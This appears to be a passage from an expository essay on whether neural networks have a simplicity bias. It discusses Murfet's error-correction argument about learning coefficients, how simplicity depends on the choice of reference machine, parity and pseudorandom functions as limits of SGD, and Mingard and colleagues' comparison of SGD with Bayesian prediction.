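Murfet's warning that λ is not program length applies even when the learner searches over programs. In a note from early 2024, he imagined a computer that sometimes misreads the symbols of its program. The probability q of misreading a symbol can vary continuously, so the program has a learning coefficient. An error-free program is the point where every q is zero. He also assumed a little noise in the observed outputs, which makes the excess loss grow like the square of the probability that the program gives a wrong result.

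If a single misreading of a symbol makes the result wrong, the probability of failure is proportional to q and the excess loss to q², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. A symbol that the computer never uses adds nothing, which is the padding argument. If the computer reads the symbol several times and the result stays correct after any s misreadings, a failure requires at least s + 1 misreadings. Its probability is then at most proportional to q^(s+1) and the excess loss at most proportional to q^(2s+2), so the symbol adds at most 1/(2s + 2) to λ. Murfet gives the weaker bound 1/(s + 2), but his calculation supports this stronger one.

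For example, a 60-bit program with no protection against misreading has λ = 30. Running it three times and taking a majority vote would protect it. Suppose the code for this takes another 20 unprotected bits. Each of the original 60 bits now adds 1/4 to λ and each of the new ones adds 1/2, so λ = 15 + 10 = 25. The new program is a third longer and takes three times as long to run, yet it is more degenerate. At ε = 2^-10, it has about 2^50 times the volume of the original, ignoring constants.

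The example weakens Gietelink Oldenziel's view only a little, because both programs compute the same function, which is simple whichever program the learner uses. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to know which algorithm a network has learned. It could also lead the learner to favor one of two functions with equally short programs, if one of them is easier to protect from errors.

Nobody knows whether training gives real networks a preference for error correction. Murfet suggests that "backup heads", parts of a transformer that take over when another part stops working, may be a sign of such a preference. He later developed the note into a paper of about 90 pages, *Programs as Singularities*.

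In the note, he also wrote that the classical theory of description length does not apply to degenerate models such as neural networks. Urdshals and colleagues, including Murfet, have since extended the theory to these models in their work on compression. But they measure description length as the number of bits needed to store a given network's weights, not as the length of a program on a reference machine.

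## Whether the world is simple and whether training finds simple answers

A preference for short programs helps only if the right answers are short and training can find them. Both conditions came up in early 2026 in the comments under *Deep learning as program synthesis*, in which Furman argues that deep learning is a tractable search for simple programs built from reusable parts. Artemy Kolchinsky, a physicist who studies information and computation, asked whether networks favour each function in proportion to the chance that random weights compute it. Furman thought there was a good chance that this was about 80% of the explanation. He added that a simplicity bias explains good performance only if real tasks tend to have simple solutions.

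Gietelink Oldenziel agreed, in his reply about the simplicity bias that the world and neural networks must share. Applied to the world, "inductive bias" means that some kinds of pattern occur far more often than others. But he conceded that simplicity depends on the background language and that a change of language can make any complex object simple, a problem he called "radically tricky".

### Simple on which machine

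A universal computer can be designed so that a patternless answer table counts as simpler than addition. Suppose T is such a table for the clock-face task, about 87,000 bits long. The computer prints T whenever its program starts with a 0. If the program starts with a 1, the computer drops the 1 and runs the rest as usual, so it can run any ordinary program with one extra bit. T now has a one-bit program, which makes it simpler than addition. Solomonoff induction on this rigged computer gives T half the weight at the start, but if the data come from addition, it loses at most one bit more than it would on the ordinary computer. Solomonoff's theorem gives no reason to reject the rigged computer.

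Averaging over universal machines doesn't remove the dependence on the choice of machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that mixtures over all universal machines form the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, so the choice of machine becomes a choice of mixture weights. *Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts only predictions that hold on every universal machine, for example that a long enough run of 1s will probably continue. How long the run must be still depends on the machine, which matters for a network trained on a few thousand examples.

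Gietelink Oldenziel mentioned a proposed solution by Aram Ebtekar, who applies algorithmic information theory to physics and learning, but said he had not yet understood it. He guessed that the observer implicitly encodes a reference machine and has low algorithmic mutual information with the world. Algorithmic mutual information is the number of bits saved by describing two things together instead of separately. The rigged computer and T share about 87,000 bits, while an ordinary computer and T share almost none, so the condition excludes the rigged one.

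He then restated the idea as a different claim, that observers find their world simple relative to their own machine. An observer surrounded by coin tosses shares almost no information with them but doesn't find them simple. Low mutual information guarantees only that if an observer does find the world simple, the simplicity doesn't come from knowledge built into the observer's machine.

In comments from October 2025, Ebtekar gave a more modest answer, that the right universal Turing machine (UTM) is roughly "whichever UTM you've been given". Better machines exist, but nobody can pick one out without first looking at the data, and he holds that Solomonoff induction is already the best way to learn from data. He promised a paper on the subject.

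*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for an idealized version called oracle Solomonoff induction. The standard guarantee allows a predictor with a billion-bit description to stay a billion bits ahead. The new theorem limits the lead to the information the predictor shares with the data, so a billion irrelevant bits give it no advantage. Like the standard guarantee, the theorem compares predictors and doesn't show that the data are simple.

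Mutual information also depends on the choice of reference machine. On the rigged computer, where T takes a single bit, nothing can share much more than one bit with T, so an observer with T built in passes the test.

Physics might end this regress. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) imagine a computer with a microscopic control head that works on unlimited tape. The head is too small to hold arbitrary data, so the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple. Ebtekar and Hutter leave a rigorous argument to future work.

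They also estimate how much the choice of computer matters for entropy. Even if translating between two computers took 12 gibibytes, or about 100 billion bits, the entropies calculated with each would differ by no more than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin for any system. That is negligible for a macroscopic object, but a guarantee with 100 billion bits of slack would be useless to a learner with 3,831 examples. The 12-gibibyte figure is deliberately pessimistic, and real translations are much shorter, but an argument about learning still needs a far smaller constant than one about entropy.

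### Why the world might be simple

The success of neural networks is itself some evidence that the world is simple. Furman cites a 1989 theorem by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli about methods for approximating arbitrary smooth functions. It shows that if the weights vary continuously with the target function, the number of weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If the only restriction on the functions is a limit on their steepness, an error of 0.1 takes on the order of 10^d weights for d inputs, or about 10^100 for a hundred inputs. Real networks classify images with a million inputs, so the functions people care about must have some structure, though the theorem doesn't show that the structure is a short program.

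Gietelink Oldenziel wants to know why the world has such structure, and he fears that the answer may be some form of UDASSA, which combines the "universal distribution" with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Under UDASSA, each k-bit program that outputs an observer's experience adds 2^-k to that experience's weight, and one should reason as if one were drawn at random from all observers in proportion to their weight. Such a program typically contains the laws of a universe and instructions for locating the observer in it. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* explains why the instructions are necessary. The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so a hypothesis about what an agent will see also needs "bridge rules", which translate physical states into, say, the pixel values of its camera. These rules make the hypothesis considerably longer.

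He didn't work out the explanation, but here is how it could go, using invented numbers. Suppose specifying the laws takes 1,000 bits and specifying the observer's location takes 300. An observer in that lawful world then has a weight of 2^-1,300. Another program, only 30 bits long, just copies random bits as the experience. All its outputs together have a weight of 2^-30, which is far larger, so the universal distribution alone doesn't make an orderly experience typical.

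The explanation has to exclude nearly all random streams by appealing to observers, since random noise contains no memories or thoughts. If an experience must be compressible by more than 2,000 bits to belong to an observer, fewer than one random stream in 2^2,000 qualifies. The copying program then produces observers with a total weight below 2^-2,030, and the lawful observer outweighs them by a factor of more than 2^730. The explanation therefore depends on an independent reason to believe that observers need compressible experiences. It also depends on the choice of reference machine, because a rigged machine could give a bizarre observer a short program.

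One commenter asked Gietelink Oldenziel why he didn't count the lack of other explanations as evidence for UDASSA. That lack would be stronger evidence if UDASSA also predicted something besides the order it is meant to explain. *Law without law* (2017) tries to build physics on a related idea, the single postulate that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer will see next. Ebtekar isn't convinced that anyone can solve the problem of induction across all mathematically possible universes, though he expects universes with laws like ours to produce minds with similar built-in priors.

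Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory can't fill the gap either. Besides objecting that the proof works for any positive weights, he points out that every actual prediction algorithm approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine, because one can choose a universal machine and a time limit so that the algorithm is the only program the machine runs. Saying that networks approximate Solomonoff induction is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the machine. His earlier paper, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), concludes that the theory's supposed assumption of simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, or computability.

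This criticism doesn't refute Gietelink Oldenziel's requirement, which is only that two biases match. But he can't cite Solomonoff induction as a reason to expect them to match.

### Whether training gets there

Kolchinsky replied that a simplicity bias differs from the usual inductive biases, such as a good prior over images, because it is supposed to work in every domain. If ordinary architectures already provide it, the hard part is drawing a function from that prior that also fits the training data, which is what training does. He also saw a conflict with practice, where generalization depends on the choice of architecture and on data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored photographs with the same labels. He took this to mean that networks need some bias beyond simplicity, or possibly that the constant in Kolmogorov complexity matters more when data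 are scarce.

The second possibility fits the idea of an architecture as a reference machine. Suppose one architecture can express the right function in 1,000 fewer bits than another. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the second architecture needs roughly 1,000 more labels to make up the difference. This matters a lot if there are only 500 photographs, but very little if there are a billion.

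Training raises a different problem, because a Bayesian learner considers all settings of the weights at once, while SGD has one setting at a time and changes it in whatever direction lowers the loss nearby. The parity task shows how much this difference can matter. Each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of three particular bits are 1. The learner doesn't know which three.

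There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible triples. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each example eliminates any given wrong triple with probability one half. After 15 examples, an average of 0.6 wrong triples remain, and after 20 examples only 0.02. A Bayesian learner that also had to discover that the rule was a parity would need only about one more example for each extra bit in the rule's description.

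Gradient training is much slower because a partly correct answer brings no improvement. A network that relies on two of the right bits and ignores the third does no better than chance. One commenter under Furman's post described an analysis of a unit that sums all its inputs. Its gradient contains a signal about the right bits, but the signal shrinks exponentially as the number of relevant bits grows. The commenter estimated that finding k relevant bits out of n takes close to n^k steps, which here is 50³ = 125,000. With four relevant bits, the Bayesian learner needs about 18 examples, while gradient training needs roughly six million steps.

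The commenter called this the computational limit, but it applies to gradient-like methods, not to every algorithm. Without noise, each example is a linear equation in 50 unknowns, so Gaussian elimination finds the three bits from little more than 50 examples.

Furman's favourite example is pseudorandom functions. These are short programs with a secret key, and no fast algorithm can distinguish their outputs from coin tosses. If the key has 128 bits, about 128 yes-or-no outputs are enough in principle to identify it. A Bayesian learner would find it, because some setting of a large network's weights contains both the program and the key. But SGD runs in polynomial time. If it learned to predict such a function, it would provide a fast way to distinguish the outputs from coin tosses, breaking the cryptography that relies on them. The same is true of any fast learner. Parities and pseudorandom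 functions both have short programs, so training may fail to find a simple answer even when one exists.

### Local search and degeneracy

The researchers Dmitry Vaintrob and Kaarel had made the same objection in the 2024 discussion of Bushnaq's talk. Kaarel used parity as an example and doubted that local search could invent wheels or most mathematical concepts. Vaintrob argued that training tends to find the most efficient solution among those close to what the network has already learned, so some route, possibly indirect, has to lead from the random starting weights to the final algorithm. He thought a network that already had concepts of language and logic could solve parity, but not with the solution a Bayesian learner would prefer.

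Bushnaq agreed that the route matters and described his slides as a simplified first story. He replied to Kaarel that a search can be local from second to second without being local in the long run, because its current position influences which problem it tries next. This is plausible for a person inventing a car, but it doesn't help a network trained on a fixed set of parities.

In *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes*, Kaarel questions whether Bayesian learning with networks generalizes well at all. If it is a different algorithm from SGD, SGD's success is little evidence that it does. He suspects that infinitely wide networks behave rather like polynomial fits because they don't learn intermediate variables, but he warns that his calculation may be wrong. He also notes that the padding argument is about programs, and that nobody has worked out a setting in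 which choosing circuits uniformly at random resembles preferring small ones.

Furman, by contrast, thinks that SGD's own dynamics favour degeneracy. The loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute, so the gradient is zero in any direction that leaves the function unchanged, and close to zero where the function barely changes. Degenerate regions are therefore hard for SGD to leave.

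For example, suppose a unit contributes w₁w₂ to the output and the ideal contribution is 1, so the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². At w₁ = w₂ = 0.01, the slope of the loss in each weight is about −0.02. If a single weight w made the same contribution of 0.0001, with loss (1 − w)², the slope would be about −2, a hundred times steeper. The unit with two weights takes much longer to contribute noticeably, and until it does, the network behaves like a smaller one.

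Furman says this mechanism and the Bayesian one push in the same direction, but they do different things. The Bayesian mechanism favours some solutions that fit the data over others, while small gradients can hold SGD at a point that fits the data badly. Small gradients also don't favour degenerate minima over ordinary ones, since the gradient vanishes at both. They are a better reason to expect networks to learn simple things first than to end with simple things. Furman suggests a connection between the two, which he calls speculative. If simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones, gradient descent could build a solution in stages instead of searching at random.

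### SGD against a Bayesian prediction

Mingard and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning on a problem small enough for both. Their networks learned functions from seven bits to one bit, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions. With 64 inputs used for training, 2^64 functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the data. A learner that chose one of these at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

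They estimated the prior by drawing random weights 100 million times for a network of ten layers, each 40 units wide. They measured a function's complexity K by how much a Lempel-Ziv method, a standard kind of compression, shortened its table of outputs. They adjusted the simplicity bias by changing the spread of the random weights. At a spread of 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^-K. The number of functions rises as 2^K, so each level of complexity was about equally likely overall. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but there were so many more complex functions that random weights almost always gave a complex one.

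To predict the result of training on m examples, they multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by (1 − error)^m, the chance that a function with that error rate fits all m examples. They averaged this factor over the five most accurate functions at each level. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples about once in 850 tries, while one that is wrong on one input in 128 does so about 60% of the time.

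They then trained networks with a variant of SGD from 1,000 random starts, stopping each one once it fit all its training data. The prediction captured the main trends in the complexity of the learned functions for three target functions and several training set sizes. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker simplicity bias generalized much worse. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly.

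This is good evidence that the prior matters, because generalization changed when they changed the bias. Exact Bayesian calculations for infinitely wide networks also closely matched SGD on the same small problem, which answers part of Kaarel's doubt. Networks with a weaker simplicity bias also had higher error on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, but these tasks were too large for the full Bayesian prediction. Sterkenburg finds the match between the prior and real data interesting, but he objects to treating one compression method as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. He thinks that after identifying the bias, researchers still have to work out which kinds of data it suits.

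The experiment is also too small to show the gap that appears with parity. Three relevant bits out of seven give only 35 candidate sets, and 7³ is only 343. Mingard and colleagues say their account concerns why networks generalize at all, and that SGD may add useful biases of its own, especially in learning features.

Stopping at the first perfect fit also misses grokking. At that point the clock-face transformer would have counted as a memorizer, but a Bayesian learner with the odds from the padding argument would already have chosen addition.
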